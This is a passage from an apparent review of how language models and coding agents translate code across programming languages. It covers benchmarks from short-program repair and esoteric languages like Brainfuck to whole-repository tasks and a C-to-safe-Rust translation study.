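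Weaker models failed mostly because their code did not compile. The share of such programs was 76% for Dolphin-Phi-2 and 14% for Codestral.

Kowalczuk and colleagues then gave five related models one chance to repair their failed translations. The new prompt contained the source code, the faulty translation and either the error message or the failing input with the expected and actual outputs. Codestral's score rose from 56.3% to 70.3%, so it repaired about a third of its failures. Mixtral's rose from 23.1% to 33.2%, and Mistral's only from 8.5% to 11.7%.

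Repair sometimes replaced one error with another. Codestral removed many of the unused imports and variables that the Go compiler rejects, but some of the programs then turned out to have logic errors. The share of Dolphin-Mistral's programs that did not compile rose from 46% to 51% after repair.

The score after repair is a more lenient measure than pass@1, because the prompt can include inputs and outputs from the tests that decide the score. The procedure is realistic, since a programmer with the original program could produce the same feedback, but new tests would be needed to rule out programs that merely fit the examples. Kowalczuk and colleagues also treat their scores as an upper bound for models of this kind. Whole classes are much harder to translate than short programs, and whole C projects are harder still to translate to Rust.

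### Going through an intermediate step

Describing the program in words before translating it nearly halved the scores of both Mistral models. For Dolphin-Mistral, the share of programs that did not compile fell from 46% to 42%, but the share with wrong output rose from 15% to 26%. A description in words easily omits details that the tests check, such as how to treat an empty list.

Pseudocode keeps more of the program's structure. Chen, Xu and colleagues tested it as an intermediate step in translation, using 323 LeetCode problems, 30 language pairs and five models. They took the prompt for writing the pseudocode from PseudoEval, a benchmark that uses pseudocode to separate a model's ability to solve a problem from its ability to write the solution in Python, C++ or Rust. The table gives pass@10, averaged over the models.

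| Ten attempts made up of | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translations | 92.1% | 82.9% | 62.0% |
| Translations from pseudocode alone | 86.3% | 73.9% | 51.9% |
| Translations from pseudocode with the source attached | 92.7% | 83.6% | 63.7% |
| Five direct, five from pseudocode alone | 95.8% | 88.7% | 69.5% |
| Five direct, five from pseudocode with the source | 95.9% | 89.1% | 70.5% |

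Pseudocode alone lowered the scores, especially for weak models. On hard problems, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B fell from 54% to 33%, while the 32B version lost only three points. Combining the two methods gave the best results.

Chen, Xu and colleagues explain the gain by the strengths of each method. One of their examples is a line of Python that replaces every item of a circular list with the smaller of itself and its left neighbor:

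```python
A = [min(A[i], A[i-1]) for i in range(len(A))]
```

DeepSeek-Coder-V2 Lite mistranslated a line of Python that builds a new list from the old values. Its Java loop overwrites the array as it goes, so later steps use values that have already changed. For the list [2, 3, 1], Python gives [1, 2, 1] and the Java loop gives [1, 1, 1]. When given pseudocode that described "a new array", the model used a temporary array and translated the line correctly.

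Some of the gain may come simply from adding a second prompt. The models ran at a low-randomness setting, where ten direct attempts tend to resemble each other, and any second prompt would add variety. Chen, Xu and colleagues did not test a mixture of two direct prompts, which would have separated the two explanations. The mixture also depends on tests to pick out the working program. This is reasonable in translation, because the original program supplies the expected outputs, but a user who asks only once gets no benefit from the mixture.

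They found the largest gains when translating from a flexible language such as Python to a rigid one such as Go, and when Rust was involved. This fits the evidence that much of the difficulty comes from translating out of Python.

A third programming language can also serve as the intermediate step. *InterTrans* (Macedo, Tian and colleagues, 2024) builds a tree of possible translation routes. In its example of translating Python to Java, with at most three translations per route, the tree has 21 routes. One is direct, four go through one other language and 16 go through two. The system tries the shortest routes first, runs each Java program against the tests and stops as soon as one passes.

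InterTrans raised computational accuracy by 18 to 43 percentage points compared with ten direct attempts, depending on the model and test set. The best model, Magicoder, reached 87 to 95%. These figures are not pass@1, because the same tests are used to end the search and to compute the score. The comparison may also be uneven, because InterTrans can submit up to 21 programs with the settings of the worked example, while the direct method submits only ten.

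Tao and colleagues measured a smaller effect with a stricter design. They had Code Llama 13B translate Python into an intermediate language, tested the result, and then made a single final translation. Using Go as the intermediate language raised the average score from 66.9% to 71.3%, while TypeScript lowered it to 64.3%. Go programs consist mostly of plain loops and conditions, which may be easier to translate than Python's compact expressions. Rewriting the Python program in that plain style raised the average to 69.7%, so more than half of the gain from Go was possible without an intermediate language.

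A prompt asking for a line-by-line translation scored two to three points below a plain request in the same study, probably because a good translation often needs a different number of lines.

### Correct translations that run slowly

A translation can pass every test and still be too slow to use. One of the problems in TRACE is Stein's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by subtracting and halving. Code Llama 34B translated it from C++ to Python but moved the halving out of the loop. On small inputs the program was as fast as a correct one. For 2147483647 and 2147483629 it took 11.2 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for GPT-4o mini's translation. Because the two numbers differ by only 18, a program that doesn't halve inside the loop may need over 100 million subtractions.

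Gong and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs that generate demanding inputs, and kept the ten hardest for each problem. They then compared each correct translation with the fastest and the most memory-efficient ones for the same task. Of the correct translations, 23.5% used more than twice the time or memory of the best.

That figure does not apply to translation in general, because Gong and colleagues selected tasks on which efficiency varies. They started with 2,828 tasks and dropped 940 because correct translations differed too little in efficiency and another 309 because the programs used too few resources to matter.

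Among 327 inefficient translations, about two-thirds used a poor equivalent for something in the source. For example, a model may translate Java's `HashMap` into C++'s `std::map`, which keeps its keys sorted and is slower to search than `std::unordered_map`. Another 22% wasted memory, and 12% used a worse algorithm or missed a fast built-in operation. The last group included the worst cases, with an average slowdown of 372 times and a median of 3.2 times.

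Models that were more often correct did not write faster code. Claude 4 with reasoning passed the most tasks (95.5%), but translations by Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, which passed 91.6%, ran faster on average. The gap in speed was wider among the correct translations alone.

Changing the prompt brought small improvements. Telling the model to write efficient code made little difference. Two examples of efficient translations raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 89.5% to 93.9% and its speed score from 48.8 to 51.6 out of 100. Claude 4 gained more speed from revising its code after seeing how it ran, but slightly fewer of its translations were then correct.

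## Esoteric languages, with one prompt and with tools

Esoteric programming languages often lack the variables, loops and functions that make Java and C# fairly easy to translate into each other. People invent them as jokes, puzzles or experiments, and the Esolang wiki describes some as made mainly to be weird and hard to program in. Hardly anyone uses them for practical work, so a model has little public code to learn from. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on five of these languages.

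### Five unusual languages

The best known of the five is Brainfuck. A Brainfuck program works on a row of memory cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. There are only eight commands:

| Symbol | Effect |
|---|---|
| `>` and `<` | move the pointer one cell to the right or left |
| `+` and `-` | add one to the current cell, or subtract one |
| `,` | read one character of input into the current cell |
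| `.` | print the current cell as a character |
| `[` and `]` | repeat the part in between until the current cell is zero |

The program `,>,[<+>-]<.` adds two cells together. Written out with a note for each step, it looks like this:

```
,       read a character into cell 0
>       move to cell 1
,       read the next character into cell 1
[       as long as cell 1 is not zero:
  <+      go to cell 0 and add one
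  >-      go back to cell 1 and subtract one
]
<       go to cell 0
.       print cell 0 as a character
```

Computers store the digits 0 to 9 as the codes 48 to 57. For the input `23`, the cells hold 50 and 51, so the program prints the character with code 101, the letter "e". Another 48 minus signs before the final full stop would make it print 5. Even then, it would work only for two single digits with nothing between them and a sum below ten. One problem in EsoLang-Bench asks for the sum of two numbers on a line such as `999 1` or `-3 10`. A Brainfuck program for this has to skip the space, handle minus signs and spread each number over several cells, because one cell cannot hold 1000.

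The other four languages are unusual in different ways:

- A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters. A pointer travels across the grid and turns when it meets certain commands. The program `"!dlroW olleH">:#,_@` puts the letters of its message on a stack, where the last item in is the first out, and then runs back and forth over `:#,_` to print one letter per round.
- Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. To store 65, the code for "A", a program has two spaces for the command, a third for the plus sign, then 65 in binary (1000001) with tabs for ones and spaces for zeros, and finally a line break.
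- Unlambda has no variables. Programs consist of functions applied to other functions, and even a number has to be built that way.
- Shakespeare programs look like plays, and the characters are the variables. A pleasant noun is worth 1 and each adjective doubles it, so "a big big cat" is 4.

### One prompt, with documentation

Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems and used the same ones in every language. A program counted as correct only if it passed all six tests. They sorted the problems into four levels of 20 by how complex the solution is in ordinary pseudocode. An Easy problem might be to reverse a text, while one Extra-Hard problem is to find who remains when every k-th person in a circle is eliminated.

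Every prompt included 80 to 140 lines of documentation for the language, with a list of commands and some sample programs. One of the researchers used the same documentation to write solutions to most of the problems and checked the solutions with an interpreter (a program that runs code directly).

In Python, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems, and Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B solved 79 each. In the esoteric languages, the best scores with any kind of prompt were nine problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98, five in Brainfuck, two in Shakespeare, one in Unlambda and none in Whitespace. No model solved a problem above the Easy level in these languages.

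The table adds up the published scores of five models in the five languages, which makes 2,000 attempts for each kind of prompt.

| Given to the model | Solved, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|
| Documentation | 26 |
| Documentation and three solved examples | 31 |
| Documentation and up to five rounds of interpreter feedback | 46 |
| The same feedback, plus advice from a separate critic | 30 |
| A plan in pseudocode first, then code and feedback | 32 |

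Sharma and Chopra report that the three examples added 0.8 percentage points on average, which was not statistically significant. The gain calculated from their table of scores is about 0.25 points. With the examples, OpenAI's model solved seven problems in Befunge-98 instead of two, and the other gains and losses cancel out.

The comparison has two flaws. First, the documentation contained sample programs, so the prompt without solved examples still included examples. The Brainfuck documentation, for instance, included a "Hello World" program, and printing "Hello World" is the first test problem. Second, the solved examples seem to come from the test set. A revision from May 2026 lists three of the 80 problems as the examples for each language, although the first version, from March, describes the examples as separate from the test.

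The Whitespace result is very odd because every model scored zero, even though the prompt contained the answers to three of the problems and a model could have copied them. Sharma and Chopra found that models wrapped their Whitespace programs in visible text even when the prompt told them not to. Whitespace ignores visible characters, but the spaces and line breaks in an English introduction count as commands and ruin the program. The researchers also checked that the models' tokenizers, which split text into tokens, can reproduce a correct program. They attribute the zero to a lack of training data. Whatever the cause, failing to copy a program doesn't show that a model can't work out the algorithm.

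Interpreter feedback helped more than the examples did. After a failed attempt, the model received its own program and, for each test, the input, the expected output, the actual output and any error message. This raised the share of problems solved from 1.3% to only 2.3%. A critic that explained the errors in words did worse than the raw feedback, perhaps because it was no better at the language than the model that wrote the code.

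It is unclear which models produced these scores. The March version lists GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking, along with o4-mini and Qwen3-235B. The May revision lists GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 instead and gives a different randomness setting, but all 20 single-prompt scores for Brainfuck and Befunge-98 are the same in both versions. New runs with new models would be very unlikely to reproduce them exactly, so the scores probably belong to the older models.

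### Languages close to Python

Examples did help in an earlier study, *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025), which covered Minipy, Pyth, Rhokell and 0815. Pyth is a "golfing" language, made for contests in which the shortest program wins. It builds on Python and shortens its functions to single characters. For example, the complete program `sQ` adds up a list, with `s` standing for the sum and `Q` for the input. Minipy is also a condensed form of Python, while 0815 looks nothing like Python.

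The researchers had models write solutions, checked them by hand and added the correct ones to later prompts as examples. With DeepSeek's solutions in the prompt, the share of correct Pyth programs on EsoEval, a set of tasks for esoteric languages, rose from 16.7% to 30.8%. In Minipy, the score on HumanEval rose from 51% to 65%.

Both of these gains are in languages based on Python. A model that sees `s` used for a sum can connect it to a function it knows well, and the rest of the program follows Python's logic. The large gains from five examples in MoonBit, which resembles Rust, fit the same explanation. Brainfuck has no comparable link to a familiar language, and an example of adding two cells does not show how to print a three-digit number.

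The workshop version of *EsoLang-Bench* concludes that examples mainly activate what a model learned in training and do not teach it anything new. The Pyth and Minipy results are compatible with that conclusion but are not a clean test of it, because the Pyth examples came from the same benchmark as the test problems, and some of the gain may come from problems that closely resemble each other.

### The same problems with files, an interpreter and three submissions

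EsoLang-Bench also tested two agents that could run code as they worked. OpenAI's Codex solved 11 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, solved 10. Each solved seven problems in Befunge-98. These scores were at most about twice those achieved with interpreter feedback alone.

Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reported far higher scores on the same problems. The study left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each model worked through a language's 80 problems in a fixed order in one long session. It could create and edit files, keep them for later problems and run code any number of times. It had up to three submissions per problem, and after each one it saw only the program's results on the six hidden tests, not their inputs or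 expected outputs.

The table shows the number of problems solved, out of 80 per language.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 24.7% |
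| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11.3% |

GPT-5.4 missed one problem out of 320. In two further sessions with each agent and language, scores stayed within two problems of the first session. The gaps between the agents are much wider than on ordinary programming tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, where an agent fixes real bugs in Python projects, the same six agents scored within 6.6 points of each other.

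Memorized answers are unlikely to explain the high scores. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and GPT-5.4 in early March, so neither is likely to have been trained on a benchmark published that March. But some of the problems are classic exercises, and the models' training data may have included Brainfuck solutions to those.

### Python programs that write Brainfuck

When working in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strong agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated the code instead of writing it directly, a technique known as metaprogramming. The instructions did not suggest this.

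Opus 4.6 switched to generating its code with Python at the fourth Brainfuck problem, the sum of two integers. It had written the first three programs by hand, the longest of which had 115 characters. Its handwritten program for the sum had 1,884 characters and failed. Opus then wrote a Python library, `bflib.py`, and used it to generate a program of 24,500 characters, which passed all six tests. It reused the library for later problems.

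A much smaller version shows the principle:

```python
class BF:
    code = ""
    pos = 0

    def emit(self, cell, symbols):
        gap = cell - self.pos
        self.code += ">" * gap + "<" * -gap + symbols
        self.pos = cell

    def add(self, src, dst):
        self.emit(src, "[")
        self.emit(dst, "+")
        self.emit(src, "-]")

bf = BF()
bf.emit(0, ",")
bf.emit(1, ",")
bf.add(1, 0)
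bf.emit(0, ".")
print(bf.code)
```

This prints `,>,[<+>-]<.`, the program explained above. The variable `pos` records the Brainfuck pointer's position, and `emit` calculates how many arrows it takes to reach the next cell. A programmer can add cell 1 to cell 40 by writing `bf.add(1, 40)`, without counting the 39 arrows in each direction. Leaving out one arrow in handwritten Brainfuck makes the commands after it act on the wrong cells.

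The agents' libraries also named cells, stored numbers as rows of decimal digits, and had functions for comparing, multiplying and printing them. GPT-5.4's library had much the same structure as Opus's. When a program failed, the agent could correct the Python code and regenerate the Brainfuck.

Every model failed at Whitespace when it had to answer a prompt directly, but with tools it was the easiest language for almost every agent. Before the first problem, Opus wrote an 84-line script that turned readable commands such as "push" and "add" into spaces, tabs and line breaks, so it never had to produce the invisible characters itself.

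### Removing the method and handing it over

To test whether the best agents needed generators, Sharma and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 again and forbade any program that writes code in the target language. They also tested whether the generators had to be in Python by requiring JavaScript or Rust instead. The table gives the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80.

| How the agent wrote Brainfuck | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
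|---|---|---|
| Directly | 29 | 27 |
| With a Python generator | 79 | 64 |
| With a JavaScript generator | 77 | 63 |
| With a Rust generator | 79 | 55 |

Without generators, GPT-5.4 solved 50 fewer problems and Opus solved 37 fewer. Scores in Befunge-98 also fell sharply. The generator's language made little difference, except that Opus did somewhat worse with Rust.

The ban probably exaggerates the effect of generators, because the researchers enforced it by taking away the command line, which also stopped agents from running quick scripts for other purposes, such as working out a character code or producing test inputs. Even so, both agents solved more than five times as many Brainfuck problems by hand as any model had in the single-prompt tests, where the best score, with feedback, was five. Newer models and more chances to run and revise the code may each explain part of the difference.

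Another experiment gave the method to three weaker agents in two forms. Some runs got only written advice based on Opus's session. The advice was to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers as decimal digits, test many inputs, and fix the generator rather than the generated code. Other runs also got a small library of working helper code, which contained no solutions to the problems.

| Agent | Brainfuck: alone | Brainfuck: advice | Brainfuck: advice and library | Befunge-98: alone | Befunge-98: advice | Befunge-98: advice and library |
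|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Written advice changed no score by more than four problems. With the library, Sonnet 4.6 solved as many Brainfuck problems as Opus had, and GPT-5.4 mini went from five to 53. Haiku 4.5 stayed near zero. Sharma and colleagues conclude that Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini had lacked the working code, not the idea.

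That conclusion is more convincing for Brainfuck than for Befunge-98. The Brainfuck library contained the parts that Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini had failed to build, such as functions for decimal arithmetic. The main item in the Befunge-98 library was a simulator, although the agents could already run programs with the interpreter. GPT-5.4 mini's rise from 11 to 64 must have another cause. Perhaps the simulator helped because an agent can open its code, see exactly how each command behaves and add its own checks.

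Extra interpreter runs and output tokens did not make up for the lack of a working method. As the researchers raised the limit on interpreter runs per problem from three to unlimited, Opus improved in both languages and Sonnet improved in Befunge-98, but Haiku stayed near zero. Opus also outperformed Sonnet while writing less, solving all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many output tokens.

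### Rare languages or hard ones

The low single-prompt scores might reflect how hard these languages are to write rather than how little of them a model saw in training, since Brainfuck would be laborious even if it were as common as Python. Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone does not explain leading models' single-digit scores, because AI systems have won medals at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved open problems in mathematics. They add that models do well in Rust, which has less public code than Python.

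Neither argument separates the two explanations. A proof can be very hard without requiring anyone to track a pointer through 24,500 symbols, and Rust is both more common than Brainfuck and easier to write. Sharma and Chopra accept that a firm conclusion about cause would require an artificial language and control over how much of it a model sees in training.

One problem in their benchmark does support them. It asks for the characters at even positions in a text, and counting from zero, Brainfuck can do this in six symbols:

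```
,[.,,]
```

The program prints a character, reads the next two and repeats with the second. Sharma and Chopra put this problem at the Medium level, where no model solved any problem with any kind of prompt. The program's length can't explain that failure.

The agents' results suggest that scarce training data was not the main obstacle for most of the problems. GPT-5.4 solved 79 Brainfuck problems when the researchers allowed generators and 29 when they did not, though it had seen the same amount of Brainfuck in training. The rarity of a language did not predict the agents' scores either. Sharma and colleagues estimate that public code contains about one Brainfuck file for every 100,000 Python files, one Whitespace file for every million and one Shakespeare file for every ten million. Yet the four best agents all did worse in Brainfuck than in Whitespace or Shakespeare.

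Brainfuck is also not as rare as the comparison with Python suggests. In an assignment at Brown University, students must find an esoteric language in which an AI system cannot, by default, write anything both interesting and correct. The instructions include a warning that a language like Brainfuck is popular enough to have a fair amount of code.

In *CFLBENCH*, Rustagi, Sohn and colleagues avoid the uncertainty about training data by inventing 19 small languages. These share a compact vocabulary similar to assembly language (a processor's low-level instructions) but differ in how a program decides which instruction to run next. The model has to work out the rules from a few examples and by running its own test programs. Because the languages look alike, researchers can compare different rules without changing how familiar the symbols are.

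The first paper interpreted the single-prompt scores as a sign of fundamental limits in how models reason about computation. The follow-up makes that interpretation hard to defend for the strongest models. A score near zero shows that a model can't write the program in one pass, and in Brainfuck this is largely bookkeeping that a short script does better. GPT-5 also did far better in Cangjie as an agent than with a plain prompt. A high score with tools is weaker evidence of skill in the language than it seems, because an agent that generates its Brainfuck from Python does most of its programming in Python and only needs to understand Brainfuck's eight commands correctly.

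The single-prompt scores also did not predict which models would do well with tools. Given only the documentation, OpenAI's model and Kimi each solved two of the 80 Befunge-98 problems in EsoLang-Bench. As agents, GPT-5.4 solved all 80 and Kimi K2.5 solved five, though the model versions probably changed between the two studies, at least for OpenAI.

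## Whole repositories in several languages

The agents that solved the Brainfuck problems wrote small programs from scratch. Most professional programmers change existing code in projects that have thousands of files and their own conventions and build tools. Syntax is a smaller part of that work, so the performance gaps between languages on short functions may not carry over to it.

### How a repository task is built and scored

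Most benchmarks of this kind follow SWE-bench, a Python test from 2023. Its tasks come from GitHub, where users report bugs or request features in "issues" and programmers propose fixes in "pull requests". Each task uses an issue whose fix the project accepted, with the code restored to its state just before the fix. The agent receives the issue and the old code and has to resolve the issue without seeing the programmer's solution.

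Suppose a library contains the averaging function from the first section, and someone opens an issue because it crashes when a list has no positive numbers. The programmer's fix comes with a new test that calls the function on `[-1, -4]` and checks that it returns `None`. This is a fail-to-pass test, which fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code. The project's older tests, which pass both before and after the fix, are pass-to-pass tests, and they catch changes that break something else. The agent solves the task only if its code passes both groups. With one attempt per task, the share of tasks solved equals pass@1.

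An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the program that lets the model read files, run commands and edit code. An agent's score always measures the two together.

The tests can also be wrong. A programmer's test may reject correct solutions because it checks for an exact error message that the issue never mentions. In *Longtail-SWE*, Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) measured the effect of faulty tests in a benchmark of 202 tasks in 13 less common languages. For 63 tasks, they had revised the tests but not the description. On these tasks, the same programs by Claude Opus 5.5 scored 29.1% with the old tests and 67.2% with the new ones. Opus 5.5 was one of the models that helped revise the tests, so some of the rise may reflect its own reading of the tasks. Even so, a gap of 20 points between two languages could come from the quality of their tests.

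### Two multilingual versions of SWE-bench

*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), from ByteDance, has 1,632 tasks in Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. The team collected pull requests from popular GitHub projects, built a working environment for each and kept only those with a clear fail-to-pass test. Then 68 hired annotators checked 2,456 candidates by hand.

*SWE-smith* (2025) introduced SWE-bench Multilingual, a smaller benchmark with 300 tasks from 42 projects. It adds PHP and Ruby to the same seven languages and is deliberately small so that testers can run it quickly.

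Both teams tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. The table combines their scores by language. MSWE-agent and MopenHands are multilingual adaptations of the scaffolds SWE-agent and OpenHands. The Python scores come from SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 SWE-bench tasks.

| Language | Multi-SWE-bench, MSWE-agent | Multi-SWE-bench, MopenHands | SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-agent |
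|---|---|---|---|
| Python (SWE-bench Verified) | 45.8% | 52.2% | 63% |
| Java | 23.4% | 21.9% | 53.5% |
| C++ | 11.6% | 14.7% | 33.3% |
| TypeScript | 11.2% | 2.2% | 34.9%, with JavaScript |
| C | 8.6% | 8.6% | 26.7% |
| Rust | 6.7% | 15.9% | 58.1% |
| Go | 5.4% | 7.5% | 31.0% |
| JavaScript | 4.8% | 5.1% | 34.9%, with TypeScript |
| PHP | – | – | 48.8% |
| Ruby | – | – | 43.2% |

Python had the highest solve rate in every column, but the ranking of the other languages varied. With closely related scaffolds, the same model solved 7% of the Rust tasks in Multi-SWE-bench and 58% of those in SWE-bench Multilingual, where Rust ranked second to Python. Multi-SWE-bench's Rust tasks are probably much harder. More than half come from clap, a library for reading command-line options, and the programmers' fixes for those tasks changed 147 lines on average. The median fix in SWE-bench Multilingual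 changed ten lines.

*Multi-SWE-bench* offers three explanations for Python's lead: its tasks are harder than the Python ones, the scaffolds were designed for Python, and some languages are inherently more complex. Harder tasks explain only part of the gap. Annotators estimated that 77% of the new tasks would take a programmer more than 15 minutes, compared with 61% of the Python ones. But among tasks of 15 minutes or less, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with MopenHands still solved 72% in Python, 48% in Java, 21% in Rust and 11% in Go.

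There is good evidence for the second explanation. Before the team adapted OpenHands, it turned tabs into spaces when it saved an agent's changes, so the changes could not be applied. This mattered especially in Go. A third scaffold listed a project's whole file structure in the prompt, and for some TypeScript projects the list was too long for the model. Neither failure is related to how well the model writes Go or TypeScript. TypeScript's fall from 11.2% to 2.2% between two scaffolds also fits this explanation.

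The third is the weakest. The team describes TypeScript and JavaScript as dynamically typed, although TypeScript is statically typed. It also names manual memory management as a difficulty in Rust and Go, but Go manages memory automatically.

The choice of projects also makes languages hard to compare. Of the 428 Go tasks in Multi-SWE-bench, 397 come from a single project, GitHub's command-line tool. Of the 356 JavaScript tasks, 272 come from the web framework Svelte. In SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude solved two of the 14 tasks from the Go web server Caddy and 11 of the other 28 Go tasks. In Rust, it solved all five tasks from the shell nushell and two of the seven from the code checker Ruff. SWE-bench notes that Rust had the highest score although its fixes were longer on average, and concludes that it is hard to say which factors matter most.

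### Scores in late 2026

The large gap between Python and the other languages has closed on these tasks. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 63% on SWE-bench Verified and 43% on SWE-bench Multilingual. In September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, and by November LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multilingual* listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 96.6%, averaged over five trials. That leaves about ten of the 300 tasks unsolved. Even if all ten were in Go, the model would have solved 76% of the Go tasks.

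Weaker models leave more room for gaps between languages. In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 124 billion weights on recordings of agents at work. Its best version solved about 66% of SWE-bench Multilingual, leaving about a hundred tasks unsolved.

Longtail-SWE covers languages in which models scored poorly on short functions, including Haskell, Julia, Lua, R and Scala. Opus 5.5, the best of the nine model configurations tested, solved 81.5% of the tasks overall, 93% in Haskell, 90% in Lua and 79% in R. The average solve rate across all nine was second highest in Haskell (73%), after Erlang, and lowest in Clojure (48%). Resource level does not predict this order, since R has more than six times as many public repositories as Haskell but a slightly lower average (69%).

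The benchmark has no Python tasks, so it can't measure the remaining gap with Python. Task selection may also have narrowed the gaps between the 13 languages, because the researchers removed most tasks that Qwen 3.8 27B had solved in all three attempts, which removes more tasks from languages that model handles well. Each language has only 12 to 27 tasks, and Dobrovolskii and colleagues warn that the differences reflect these particular tasks, not the inherent difficulty of the languages.

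### Large changes to very large systems

In *Lolbench*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on changes that, unlike most ten-line fixes, require understanding a whole system. Each of their 100 tasks starts from an enhancement proposal, a document in which a project's developers describe a major new feature and its design before anyone implements it. One proposal describes a new parser for CPython, the standard implementation of Python. The average proposal has about 5,000 words, the average system 2.4 million lines of code, and the developers' own solutions changed about 5,500 lines.

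The researchers paired six models with five scaffolds, which gave 28 working agents. The best agent solved 14 of the 100 tasks, so the share of fail-to-pass tests that an agent's code passed is a more informative measure than the number of tasks solved. The table gives this share averaged over the 28 agents. Project sizes are averages over each language's tasks, and the table leaves out two further tasks in C#.

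| Language | Tasks | Project with the most tasks | Average size in lines | Fail-to-pass tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ | 7 | PHP interpreter (4) | 1.9 million | 48.5% |
| Rust | 8 | Rust compiler and libraries (4) | 1.4 million | 46.3% |
| Python | 25 | CPython (18) | 1.0 million | 31.7% |
| TypeScript | 4 | TypeScript compiler (4) | 2.4 million | 21.7% |
| Go | 18 | Kubernetes (7) | 1.8 million | 13.5% |
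| Java | 36 | OpenJDK (14) | 3.9 million | 6.0% |

Results on short programs would suggest nearly the reverse of this order. On Multi-LCB's contest problems, Java was among the three best languages and Rust was well behind it.

The main reason is probably that the agents had more trouble finding the relevant code than writing valid code. Most of them spent more steps on finding it than on anything else, and their changes covered only 37 to 65% of the files that the developers had changed. When the proposal also listed the files and interfaces in the developers' solution, Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 34 tasks instead of 14, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex solved 25 instead of 3. The difficulty of finding the right files depends on a system's size and structure, and the Java systems were the largest. Size is not the whole explanation, because the agents scored higher on the C and C++ systems than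 on the smaller Python ones.

The measure also affects the order of the languages. It pools all the tests in a language, so tasks with more tests count for more. Opus 5 in Claude Code passed 59.4% of the C and C++ tests without completing any task, while in Python it passed 78.5% and completed eight of 25 tasks. Python again comes first when the languages are ranked by completed tasks, with a best score of 32%, compared with 11 to 14% in Java, Go, Rust, and C and C++.

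The languages also have no projects in common, because the researchers assigned one language to each project. All 18 CPython tasks count as Python, for example, though much of CPython is written in C. C and C++ have seven tasks between them, so a single task changes their completion rate by 14 percentage points. The results support comparisons between agents on the same tasks, but they can't show that models handle Rust better than Java.

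### Translating whole C projects into safe Rust

Models translating short programs mostly have to get one function right. *CRUST-Bench* (Khatry, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects 100 C projects that average 958 lines and about 35 functions. Each project comes with tests adapted from the original and a handwritten Rust interface, which defines the data types and function signatures and leaves the function bodies for the model to fill in.

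The interfaces require safe Rust, the part of the language in which the compiler guarantees that a program never uses memory incorrectly. C functions often pass around pointers, which are plain memory addresses. A C function that finds the largest item in a list might have this signature:

```c
int *find_max(int *items, size_t count);
```

The C compiler does not know whether `items` is a valid address, whether `count` is right or whether the result may be empty. A safe Rust interface has to state all of this:

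```rust
pub fn find_max(items: &mut [i32]) -> Option<&mut i32> {
    unimplemented!()
}
```

Here `&mut [i32]` is a borrowed list that carries its own length, and `Option` has the same role as in the averaging function. The compiler also checks that the program doesn't use the result after the list is gone. A tool can avoid these checks by translating C line by line into Rust's `unsafe` mode, but then the new program keeps the old one's memory errors.

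A translation counts as correct only if it follows the interface, compiles and passes every test. The strongest models, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, managed this for 13 to 15% of the projects on the first attempt and 32 to 37% after three rounds of repair with error messages. Repairing with SWE-agent worked no better than this simple loop. The models saw the tests from the start, so the scores are somewhat lenient.

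Whole repositories are harder to translate than short programs partly because errors compound across functions. If a model translated each function correctly 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all 31 functions of an average interface right only about 20% of the time (0.95³¹ ≈ 0.20). The functions also have to follow consistent rules about which code may change a piece of data, and one wrong choice can stop the whole project from compiling. These models are well over a year old, so their scores are weak evidence of what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

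RepoTransBench also tests whole-repository translation, but between more languages. Jiang and colleagues list its languages as C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, MATLAB and Python, and the models they list include Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek models. The agent alternates between reasoning and actions such as reading files, because the translation must also reproduce the repository's build settings and the links between its files.

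### Bun: half a million lines from Zig to Rust

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used toolkit that runs JavaScript programs, from Zig to Rust. He had created Bun in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days. Bun was more than 500 times the size of the average project in CRUST-Bench. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

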